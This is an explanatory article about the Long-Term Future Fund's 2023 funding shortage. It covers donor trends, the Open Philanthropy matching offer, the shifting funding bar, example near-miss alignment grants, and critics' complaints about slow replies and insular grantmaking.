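# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding shortage and independent alignment researchers

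## How the fund ran short of money in 2023

### The fund and its growth

The Long-Term Future Fund used donations to make mostly small grants to people trying to make global catastrophes less likely. Most of its supporters came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and working time where they will do the most good. In December 2020, the fund named advanced AI and pandemics as the risks it prioritised most, and AI later took up most of its grantmaking. EA Funds, which ran it, also had three sister funds, for animal welfare, global health, and the movement's own infrastructure. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and no longer exists. Its managers stepped back in August 2026, as Caleb Parikh, who led it by then, explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI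 Fund, it reported that the old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total.

Many of the fund's recipients were individuals. The payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Daniel Filan received $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast on AI risk. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000, half of a two-year stipend for mathematical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, received $316,000.

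Anyone could apply at any time for almost anything within the fund's remit. A few fund managers, nearly all with other jobs, evaluated and scored the applications. Asya Bergal chaired the group from February 2021, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds.

Rolling applications were fairly new. In 2020 the fund still ran three fixed rounds a year, and Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, called the switch the biggest change of her time as chair. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Applications had roughly quadrupled and spending had risen sevenfold. The fund also funded a larger share of applications, about 30% compared with 16% in 2020.

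The fund had planned to grow before it had the money, so its growth depended on continuing to find new donors. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the managers expected to spend $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and had already applied to another funder for $1–1.5 million to fill a gap.

### More applicants, fewer donations

For most of 2022, money was unusually easy to find. The crypto exchange FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September 2022 it had awarded $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). That is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in its whole existence. FTX collapsed in November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned on the 10th. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable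 to honour many of the grants it had already committed, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

The managers described the damage to the Long-Term Future Fund as mostly indirect. Bergal wrote that the collapse brought in more applications and made each decision harder, because rejected applicants now had fewer other funders to apply to. The managers raised the funding bar at the end of 2022 for the same reason.

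FTX's collapse explains only part of the extra demand. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. The average roughly doubled in 2022, but FTX did not collapse until November of that year, so most of the rise probably came before the collapse. Only the later increase from 69 to 90 fits the collapse well. Bergal, who had pushed for rolling applications, named herself as the person most responsible for the increase in applications.

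Donations, meanwhile, fell. EA Funds' August 2023 appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund), put donations to the LTFF in 2022 at $7.4 million, already less than it granted that year. By the summer of 2023 the fund was receiving roughly $100,000–120,000 a month. The two figures are not quite comparable, because many people give in December and a few large gifts can dominate a year, but the drop is steep even with a generous allowance for the season.

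EA Funds said that technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly, which hurt its usual donors, and that other organisations that had lost FTX money were now asking the same donors for help. Parikh also admitted to spending relatively little time on donor relations, preferring to attract good applications and improve the grantmaking. As a result, when money became harder to raise, the fund had more applicants than ever and little fundraising in place.

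### The separation from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in this community, had covered much of the difference. It supplied 40% of the fund's 2022 money according to the August appeal and about 45% according to the payout report. Neither document explains the discrepancy. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' entire operating budget.

The two organisations also shared people. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund, and Max Daniel worked there while chairing the infrastructure fund. Both reported at Open Philanthropy to Claire Zabel, who regularly advised Parikh and sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

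In an update in early August 2023, EA Funds announced that it and Open Philanthropy were separating. The chairs would step down, Parikh would meet a different board member, and Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to the two funds. For six months, it would instead add $2 for every $1 others donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation earlier in the year, but Parikh wrote that both sides had become more interested in having an independent grantmaker after the FTX Future Fund shut.

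Parikh's reasons were largely about independent judgement. Small projects would depend less on one funder's opinion and feel freer to disagree with it. EA Funds could back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Some fund managers had been giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight than even its own grantmaker thought necessary, and Parikh hoped they would feel less beholden to it. Each organisation would also be less exposed to the other's mistakes, which the later appeal linked to Open Philanthropy's concern for its reputation.

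In the same update, Zabel, writing for Open Philanthropy, said she wanted the funds to rely less on Open Philanthropy's assessment of them, and to have time to find other supporters while they kept funding strong applicants. She said Open Philanthropy was trying to balance supporting other grantmakers, to guard against its own blind spots, with keeping money for the projects it liked best. The match was meant to amplify outside donors' judgement, and she warned readers not to take it as a strong endorsement. Without the match, the money would probably go to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, which aims to benefit future generations. A donor who gave $1 to attract $2 was therefore mostly moving that $2 away from those other grants.

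The match still had an advantage for donors. Under fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could respond to a dollar raised from the public by giving a dollar less, so the donor would in effect have been funding Open Philanthropy's other projects. Under the match, public donations led Open Philanthropy to give more.

Parikh acknowledged the drawbacks. EA Funds would have to spend much more time raising money and would probably have to reject promising applications, including some above other funders' bars. Good replacements for the two chairs would also be hard to find.

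Some readers suspected a simpler motive, that the fund might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's standard for grants. Commenting on the EA Funds appeal, a forum user called MichaelStJules pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently raised that standard, and that about half of its past longtermist grants would no longer meet it. On this reading, the match looked like a last large grant before Open Philanthropy ended its support. Zabel's wording is compatible with this explanation.

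The sums fit this explanation less well. By the appeal's figure, the fund paid out roughly $12 million in 2022. Forty per cent of that is a little under $5 million a year, and the match offered up to $3.5 million in six months. Open Philanthropy also still gave some support afterwards. Its *EA Funds operating expenses* (2025) records a later grant of $602,000 towards EA Funds' running costs. But Open Philanthropy's money became less certain in August 2023, because the fund could now draw on it only as fast as other donors gave, and the fund had just admitted to being out of practice at finding donors.

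### The size of the gap

Parikh and the fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who writes online as Linch, set out the full calculation in the appeal they published on 29 August.

The fund's managers wanted to make grants of $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months. They added $200,000 for the fund's share of EA Funds' operating costs, for a total of $6.2 million. Based on recent months, they expected individual donors to give about $0.7 million without a special appeal. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million, bringing the expected funding to $2.1 million and leaving $4.1 million to raise.

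To raise that sum, donors needed to give an extra $2 million, rather than the third (about $1.4 million) that an uncapped 2:1 match would have required. Open Philanthropy would contribute at most $3.5 million, and matching the expected donations would already use $1.4 million of it. The remaining $2.1 million would match the next $1.05 million from donors, for a total of $3.15 million. Donors would have to give the last $0.95 million without a match.

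If donors give *d* million dollars in total, the fund receives 3*d* million if *d* is below 1.75, and *d* + 3.5 million otherwise. Setting *d* + 3.5 equal to 6.2 gives *d* = 2.7, which is the expected $0.7 million plus $2 million more.

Four weeks earlier EA Funds had asked for much less:

| Over six months | Update, early August | Appeal, 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Spending wanted | $6.0M | $6.2M |
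| Donations expected anyway | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| The same after matching | $2.16M | $2.1M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations requested | $1.27M | $2.0M |

The shortfall was nearly the same in both requests. For the lower request, EA Funds had divided it by three, which assumed that every new dollar would attract a match. But donors would then have given about $2 million in total, and matching stopped at $1.75 million. Correcting for that limit adds roughly $0.5 million to the request, and the operating costs, which the update had left out, add the other $0.2 million.

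The estimated shortfall also depended on the assumed spending rate of $1 million a month. Bergal had based that rate on the funding bar the fund adopted after November 2022 and on the money available across the field. The fund had spent about that much, on average, in March, April and May 2023. But over the sixteen months to April 2023, the managers had recommended $13 million in grants, or about $0.8 million a month. At that rate, the shortfall would have been nearer $3 million than $4.1 million.

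### From July to December

On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870.53 in reserve, enough for about one month at its recent spending rate. Bergal and colleagues said they wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, and in the meantime they put some applications that were above its bar for funding on hold.

The shortage was partly a matter of timing, since the managers expected larger donors to come forward later in the year and the usual rise in gifts in December. Asked in the comments how urgent the appeal was, Parikh guessed that $100 at the end of August was worth as much to the funds as $140 three months later, or $350 in six months, once the match had run out. Another commenter, TylerMaule, found this hard to believe, since the first figure implies an interest rate of about 160% a year. Many of the grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so TylerMaule asked why the funds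 couldn't pay half now and the rest when the money arrived, or borrow $300,000 against December's donations. Linch replied that the funds could borrow against firm written promises, though this would be costly to arrange, but that they shouldn't plan around vague hopes of a windfall.

The appeal quickly raised about $1.1 million by 13 September, counting only money in the bank and very credible promises, and matching brought the total to $3.3 million. That allowed the fund to spend around $550,000 a month for the next six months, a little over half the target. Linch (2023) judged that the fund was no longer very short of money for that period, but could still make good use of another $450,000 a month. About $650,000 more in donations would use up the match.

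By 21 December, donors had given at least $1.75 million, enough to commit all of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million in matching funds more than a month before the offer expired. The Long-Term Future Fund had therefore secured at least $5.25 million since August, or about 85% of the $6.2 million its managers wanted. The infrastructure fund, which had the same offer, had used only $1.3 million of its allowance.

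One larger donor did appear, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of Tallinn and others, listed nothing for the Long-Term Future Fund in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $564,000 from Tallinn, along with $197,659 of his money through a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants. Open Philanthropy had excluded from the match anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the field, because it did not want the Long-Term Future Fund to rely on existing major donors. Tallinn was the largest funder of a round expected to distribute $21.29 million in half a year, so his grants probably did not count towards the match. If his grants came on top of the match, the total was about $6 million, close to the full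 amount the managers had asked for.

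## The fund managers' case that good research was going unfunded

The managers based their case for more money on the quality of the applications they were turning down. To measure that quality, one manager acted as principal investigator for each application, weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. If the average was above the funding bar, the fund made the grant.

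### How the bar moved

When scores are averaged, one very high score can make up for several low ones. With a bar of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 pass because they average 3.0, but three scores of 2.8 do not. In the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described a $99,330 grant for online AI safety resources that divided the managers. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two others who had looked at it in detail doubted that it met the bar. The managers voted, and the grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because the managers believed that individual excitement was better than consensus at finding the few grants that matter a great deal.

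Until November 2022 the bar was 2.0. It rose to 2.5 after FTX's collapse, then rose further in the summer of 2023, when the fund was short of cash, reaching 2.9 by August. It peaked around September. The managers lowered it as donations came in, and by the spring of 2024 it was roughly back to its early 2023 level. Meanwhile, they had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain what a neural network is doing by examining its internal workings, because other funders and employers now supported that research.

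Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first rise in the bar alone would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022. This implies that more than a quarter of those grants had cleared the old bar by half a point or less. The estimate counts grants rather than dollars, and it assumes that a given score meant the same thing before and after the rise.

### What more money would have bought

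In August 2023 Parikh and Linch tried to show donors what kinds of grants fell just above and just below the fund's bar for funding. An extra gift to a charity pays for work it would otherwise have cut, though donors often assume the gift pays for the charity's average work, or even its best.

Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score. Starting from the top, he added up their costs and grouped the applications by the total budget the fund would need to reach them. He and Linch picked some at random from each group, and Linch altered and blended them into fictional grants so that readers could not identify the applicants. Each tier contains only projects that the budget for the tier above it in the table would not cover.

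| Money over six months | Bar | Examples of alignment grants added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a theoretical computer science PhD to investigate new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
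| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, after an earlier training grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10M | Below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000); travel for a student to present an alignment paper the managers thought unimportant ($2,000) |

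The $100,000 tier was not very realistic, since Linch and Parikh expected that many of the managers would quit if the fund had so little to give away. The $1 million tier was roughly what the fund could afford from its reserves and firm promises. Linch and Parikh called $5 million their target, slightly less than the $6 million for grants in the appeal later that month. The bar of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million tiers, so new donations would mostly have funded grants like the one for the master's graduate. By 13 September, Linch estimated that the fund had enough for everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier.

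I find the $7.5 million tier the most useful evidence that the supply of good applications had grown.

 

That tier used the old bar of 2.0. While that bar was in force, the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications had been good enough. If the managers were scoring consistently, more projects would have met the early 2022 standard by mid-2023 than the fund had ever funded in a six-month period.

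Linch also described a kind of applicant who often fell close to the bar, a recent graduate of a leading university who asks for a stipend for six to twelve months of independent research. A fairly prominent safety researcher is mentoring the applicant and likes the project, but the fund managers and their advisers are not excited by it. The applicant has been to reading groups or conferences and seems more able than average, but hasn't done anything exceptional. Linch thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5.

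This graduate would probably have received a stipend in the summer of 2022 and narrowly missed one in the spring of 2023. In August 2023, when the bar was 2.9, the application would have fallen well short. In the spring of 2024 it would again have narrowly missed. A better track record or signs of unusual talent could have raised the score, and evidence of dishonesty or reckless behaviour could have ruined it, but otherwise the outcome depended on when the graduate applied.

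Even if the fund had raised its $5 million target, this applicant would not have been funded, because that target corresponded to a bar of 2.5. The managers wanted to fund the better candidates who had scored between 2.5 and 2.9, and were not asking donors to bring back the standards of 2022.

### Near misses in 2023 and 2024

By November 2023 the managers had a clearer idea of what they could spend, and Parikh and Linch published a narrower list of ten fictional grants. Each was based on one to three real applications that had just missed the funding bar. They chose the most promising of their recent rejections rather than typical ones.

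One was $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies to spend six months moving into AI safety. Another was $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models. The researcher had two workshop papers, and an earlier grant from the fund had gone fairly well. The largest was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research in an expensive city. The list also included $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, so that a British think-tank fellow could take an AI policy job in the US government.

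A reader suggested also listing some grants just above the funding bar. A fund manager replied that they would look much the same, and that quality no longer dropped sharply at the bar, as it sometimes had. This helps the case for donating, since it means the next dollar would have bought about as much as the last one. By the spring of 2024 the bar had fallen so far that Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the November list as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

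The managers published another list in December 2024. It had nine grant applications, some narrowly accepted and some narrowly rejected, and one reader complained that it did not mark which were which. The applicants look stronger on paper than those of 2023. One, who had published in major machine learning venues, wanted $60,000 for six months' work on detecting deception in language models. Another needed $25,000 to finish a book on AI governance for Yale University Press. Three people with published work wanted a total of $65,000 to build a test of how far language models pursue goals.

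More experienced people may have been competing for the fund's money by then, even though the emergency was over. But the two lists are only loosely comparable, because the managers wrote both to attract donations and wrote much more about each applicant's achievements in the second.

### Money or grantmakers

Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who ran the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, made the most forceful statement in the August appeal. He thought the next $1.3 million in funding was "among the best historical grant opportunities" of his time as a grantmaker. Donors would need to give about $430,000 of it, and matching would provide the rest. Many participants in the SERI MATS training programme had applied for money to continue research they had begun there. Habryka considered these applications better than usual and very urgent, and thought many would go unfunded if donors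 waited until December.

Lawrence Chan, a guest fund manager who worked on safety standards for AI companies, had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications. He wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, and thought the fund could use another $2–3 million. With its current funding, the fund was on course to support a much smaller share.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher outside the fund, argued in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023) that money had become scarce across the whole field within a month or two. For years, grantmakers had told him that they had more money than promising people to give it to. Now he was hearing the opposite, including that Lightspeed Grants had received far more applications above its basic standard than it could fund. He concluded that grants for training and recruiting newcomers made much less sense than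 before, and that applicants might do better to ask for less.

Wentworth acknowledged that most of his evidence was word of mouth from grantmakers and that the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for his own research. His post is good evidence of what grantmakers believed that summer, but it adds little independent support for the claim that they were rejecting strong applications.

Some readers doubted that money was the real limit. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reported that Open Philanthropy staff had told them the problem was a lack of qualified people to evaluate grants. Another pointed out that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had spent over $70 million on 53 AI safety grants, an average of about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund had spent about $5 million on 135, an average of $38,000. If a small grant takes almost as much work to evaluate as a large one, a funder with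 few staff will prefer large grants to established organisations, however much money it has.

A third commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had said it raised its own bar because it was short of money. Both explanations can be right. A lack of evaluators at Open Philanthropy would have left small applicants dependent on the Long-Term Future Fund, which had evaluated their applications but could not pay for all the ones it liked. The commenter who had compared the figures reached a similar view, that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations.

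### How much money the case supported

Habryka had reservations about the fund, was not raising money for it publicly, and was unsure about the value of giving it more than about $2 million. Chan's figure was $2–3 million. The fund secured at least $5.25 million, so Habryka's strongest claim applied to only about the first quarter of what it received. The managers made a very good case for the first couple of million dollars and a weaker one for the rest.

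Managers tried to judge whether an application would reach the funding bar, not how much good it would do per dollar, so they took less care over scores that were clearly high or clearly low. The order of projects within the $100,000 and $10 million tiers therefore means little. The scores should have been more reliable around 2.5, the bar for most of the period the applications came from, and most of the new money would go to projects near that score.

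The fund could also have stretched its money by paying people less. In the earlier payout report, Habryka wrote that he set stipends at around 30% below what the recipient could earn in industry. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should cut them substantially and accept losing some talented people, but he had not made up his mind. The managers fairly often offered applicants less than they asked for, but found that a 20% cut was unattractive to many of them because they had good alternatives.

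Linch and Parikh told donors who knew of a better use for their money to give it elsewhere. Open Philanthropy added $2 to every $1 donated to the fund, so how much better that use had to be depended on how the donor valued Open Philanthropy's other grants. A donor who saw no value in them should have given to the fund unless another charity could do more than three times as much good with each dollar. If the donor thought Open Philanthropy would spend its $2 just as well elsewhere, the other charity had to be only slightly better than the fund.

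In the appeal, Linch and Parikh also acknowledged a more basic objection, that small grants support a culture of people living from one application to the next, some of whom might achieve more in a technology company, a university or a government. They regarded this problem as inherent in funding individuals and did not expect to fix it.

### Private reasons for rejection

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Linch warned that donors who find and fund people directly, as readers of the near-miss lists might have wanted to do, risk choosing badly. If a fairly well-known project has no funding, other grantmakers may already have looked at it and found a problem they cannot make public. Donors who step in then tend to end up with the projects that better-informed funders have turned down.

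Linch's anonymised examples came mostly from his own work at the fund. One academic proposed safety research that sounded new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was a common line of work. Other applicants had received a grant before and had produced mediocre work, or had produced nothing without explaining why. Sometimes a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and Linch made enquiries and found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. Several donors told another fund manager that they had backed a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would back it too, only more slowly, but in several of those cases the fund had already rejected the project.

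In a case that pointed the other way, Linch was looking into minor worries about an applicant when he learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. None of his worries came true, and he took the case as an example of the harm that too much caution can do. He also stressed that most rejections involve no secret, and that the managers reject these applications because they think the likely results are not worth the money.

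A commenter from Manifund, a platform where people can fund projects directly, questioned how much bad grants matter, arguing that a startup investor can afford 99 failures if the hundredth company is Facebook. Another reader objected that such an investor can lose only the money, whereas a bad safety grant can do harm. How much bad grants matter depends on how large and how common the harms are. If one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth -100 each and the rest are worth nothing, funding them all yields +600. If two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth -1,000 each, funding them all yields -1,000, and careful screening becomes essential. The Manifund commenter thought the first case more likely, but neither side had data.

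Adverse selection supports the fund's appeal because it is a reason to pay for experienced grantmakers, but it also makes the appeal harder to check. The fictional grants left out most of the information about the applicants, which the managers said greatly influenced their decisions. Donors could judge whether the projects sounded worthwhile but had to trust the managers' assessment of the applicants.

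### Evaluations of past grants

Showing how earlier grants had turned out would have been the best way to earn that trust. In the August appeal, Linch and Parikh wrote that EA Funds was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants. They hoped to learn how the grants compared with Open Philanthropy's and which categories had done the most good.

EA Funds did commission some of this work. A staff member later wrote that the team was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach, but did not say whether the problem was the quality of the evaluations or their findings. When asked about training stipends, the fund's team replied that it had nothing public but expected to publish something eventually. The team's own quick checks suggested that the stipends often helped people move into useful work. No outside evaluation of the stipends seems to have appeared before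 the fund closed.

An earlier review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), checked the outcomes of about two dozen grants, using public information and consulting few other people. Grants for conferences and workshops had generally delivered what they promised. Only one of the grants was for training, so the review provides almost no evidence about the stipends that later became common.

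The lack of evaluations came up again when a critic published *Review of past grants*, which examined a $100,000 grant the fund had made in July 2022 for a video game explaining an AI safety problem. The developer had produced little. Habryka, who had evaluated the application, replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant today. He said he had approved it when money was most plentiful and good projects were very hard to find. He argued that most early-stage projects fail and that a few successes can make up for the failures. He may be right, but donors can check this only if somebody counts the successes. Habryka agreed that the lack of public reviews was sad, and said that producing better ones would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

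Giving What We Can, which advises donors, gave the most favourable outside assessment in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It examined the fund in late 2023 and made it a top recommendation for reducing catastrophic risks. It found that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing between them and plenty of room for more money. It also found weaknesses in how the managers recorded their reasoning and how quickly they replied, and thought both came from trying to handle many more applications with too few grantmakers.

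Giving What We Can split its catastrophic-risk money equally between the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which mostly supports larger organisations. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, explained that Giving What We Can's researchers could not tell which fund would do more good with an extra dollar. Longview had better processes and spent more time on each grant. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would pay for, which fits its managers' claim that good research was going unfunded. But the researchers had only about ten working days to evaluate each organisation, including planning, and Giving What We Can then belonged to the same legal entity as EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund.

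## The critics' case that the fund was slow and opaque

More money would not have given the fund more people to read applications. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2023), Habryka said he wanted the fund to receive only a modest sum because it had very few staff and was slow to reply, so he doubted that it could use a large one well. He estimated that the managers made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, while the Open Philanthropy team most likely to take over some of that work made perhaps 350–450 with seven or eight. By those guesses, the fund handled about three times as many grants per full-time equivalent, though Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger.

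### Part-time managers and one chair

Bergal had given a similar explanation a month earlier, when she announced that she was stepping down. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that most managers worked three to ten hours a week around their main jobs and that nobody formally managed them. Fixed rounds let them plan for a short busy period, but rolling applications gave each applicant a separate deadline and required steady hours all year. The aftermath of FTX's collapse then took up nearly all of at least one manager's time.

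The fund's chair originally did the same work as the other fund managers and also assigned applications. By 2023 Bergal, as chair, was also tracking deadlines, and she gave a second opinion on most applications because only one other manager read them. New managers needed more of her time than experienced ones, and five permanent managers had left since she joined in 2020. Linch attributed some of the fund's past problems to her uncertainty about whether this work or her job at Open Philanthropy did more good. Bergal thought the fund had also become worse for its managers, changing from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

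Hiring was the obvious remedy, but the managers disagreed about whom to hire. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, wanted people with more time and less expertise. Bergal had tried recruits she considered weaker and found that they added to her work, because when she couldn't trust a recruit's summary of an application, she felt she had to read the whole application herself.

Joel Becker, a commenter, asked why the FTX Future Fund and Manifund had found part-time grantmakers so easily. Bergal replied that those grantmakers could choose projects that excited them, in their own time, while hers had to assess whatever applications arrived. Another commenter said that SoGive, a much smaller grantmaker, had used junior staff to take notes on calls and screen applications, and had given every applicant feedback. Parikh doubted that this would work at the fund, which had received about 1,000 applications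 in a year compared with SoGive's 26, but was becoming more interested in creating junior posts.

Bergal said in September 2023 that the fund should return to fixed rounds if it couldn't hire full-time staff, especially a chair, within a few months. The managers advertised for a full-time chair in October. By the following spring, Parikh, who already led EA Funds full-time, held the post, and Linch had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the fund. The fund continued to accept applications on a rolling basis.

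### Late replies

Bergal reported a median reply time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months. The managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. If the median includes those, people with a serious chance of a grant probably waited longer than 29 days. Esben Kran, a commenter, asked twice for the full distribution and for the figures on accepted applications, but received no answer in either discussion.

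In the September question session, commenter Ryan Carey called the fund's malfunctioning "severe". EA Funds still promised on its website to reply within eight weeks, but many applicants waited longer. Carey had heard that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the fund missed a deadline, then wait weeks more to learn what was happening. Carey accepted that the fund should receive some money for the time being, but suggested that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy might have to look elsewhere.

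The managers disagreed about whether the criticism was fair. Linch called it "very fair" and pointed impatient donors to Manifund, which he thought was faster. Parikh thought it unfair, having heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Abraham Rowe, who had raised money for many nonprofits, guessed that a two-month wait was shorter than at 80% of institutional funders. These comparisons are a reasonable defence of the fund's speed, but they don't address Carey's other complaint, that it missed deadlines it had set itself. Bergal agreed that the eight-week promise was "real bad".

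Habryka defended the fund by saying that the number of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years, and Carey conceded that a temporary surge of that size could cause chaos. Another commenter objected that the fund had time to adapt to a surge lasting up to two years. The application figures support the objection, since applications took more than two years to grow fivefold. Applications also stayed fairly close to their early 2023 level of 90 a month, judging by the 825 that the managers decided in the eleven months to March 2024, or 75 a month.

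The fund already had automatic deadline notifications, but Linch said that once a manager had ignored one deadline, the next was easier to ignore. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines. This was among the managers' four highest priorities, though not the first.

### How the shortage lengthened the wait

Linch also said the lack of money slowed replies, because the managers were holding some good applications until donations arrived and trying to pass them to other funders. He was also putting fundraising and public writing ahead of quick replies. Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, added that a higher bar made borderline decisions harder and slower, because the managers were now choosing between better projects.

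One applicant, JJ Hepburn, wrote that experience with EA Funds was "a significant part" of the decision to shut down AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that coached newcomers, published a newsletter and handled money for small projects. Hepburn, who ran the charity, was commenting on Parikh's August 2023 update about the separation from Open Philanthropy. Parikh apologised and asked for feedback.

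In the discussion of *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn said the charity had run out of money while waiting for the fund's decision. Hepburn learned only after announcing the closure that the fund's own shortage of money was why its managers hadn't decided. A few weeks earlier, a donor who could have funded the charity for a whole year had held back, mainly because the fund still hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the fund had enough money and must have private concerns about the charity.

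That donor was cautious in the way Linch recommended in his post on adverse selection, and the caution led to the wrong conclusion. A short message explaining the delay might have saved the application. Parikh and Linch had agreed that setting more accurate expectations would have raised the fund's impact by no more than 10%. They may have been right on average, but for an applicant with another donor waiting, the information could be worth as much as the grant. But Hepburn was also burnt out, and would not have wanted to apply for money again even if this grant had come through.

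In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn later argued that certainty matters more to applicants than speed, so an applicant who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. Hepburn proposed rounds in which applications and donations closed on the same day, so that the managers would know their budget and could rank all the projects against each other. One reply defended rolling applications because some of the most valuable grants need an answer very quickly, while others take far longer to evaluate. Hepburn thought different funds should serve these different needs.

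Hepburn did not want the fund to close, because it did good that nobody else was attempting. But Hepburn thought nobody starting afresh would design it the same way. Many other unhappy applicants had contacted Hepburn, who acknowledged that announcing the charity's closure had prompted many of these conversations. They are therefore poor evidence of how common bad experiences were.

### Funding within existing circles

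Kagan criticised the fund's choice of applicants. Commenting on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she described managers with very little time, little training and "a fair amount of power". To save time, they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so people they had heard of were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community, but was much less likely to spot promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets also took longer to evaluate, so the managers leaned towards funding individuals and relying on Open Philanthropy's opinion.

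She had left because, after FTX collapsed, she was busy on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed EA Funds. She decided not to return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

Kagan's account carries weight because she had seen the decisions from inside, and Hepburn noticed that people in Berkeley, a centre of the AI safety community, sometimes described very different experiences from people elsewhere. But the fund does not seem to have published separate acceptance rates for applicants its managers knew and those they didn't, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was. Some advantage was also hard to avoid, because the managers had learned about dishonest applicants through the same networks. Without those networks, they would have needed far more time to check each stranger.

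When EA Funds announced the fund's closure, Parikh still defended part-time managers, arguing that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with technical work and the problems of building organisations, and so rarely develop deep views of their own. The fund had relied on people who spent most of the week doing the kind of work it funded. For the successor fund, EA Funds instead hired a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin.

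The closure renewed concerns about insularity. The old managers planned to distribute much of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started. The platform waived its fees to avoid a conflict of interest, but a reader replied that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, since many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

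### From payout reports to a database

Until the end of 2021, the managers regularly published detailed reasons for their grants. Bergal's forum profile lists payout reports for May, July and December of that year, then none until August 2023. In the meantime, EA Funds launched a public database that gave each grant's recipient, amount and a short project summary, but not the managers' reasons. EA Funds described the old reports as excellent but time-consuming.

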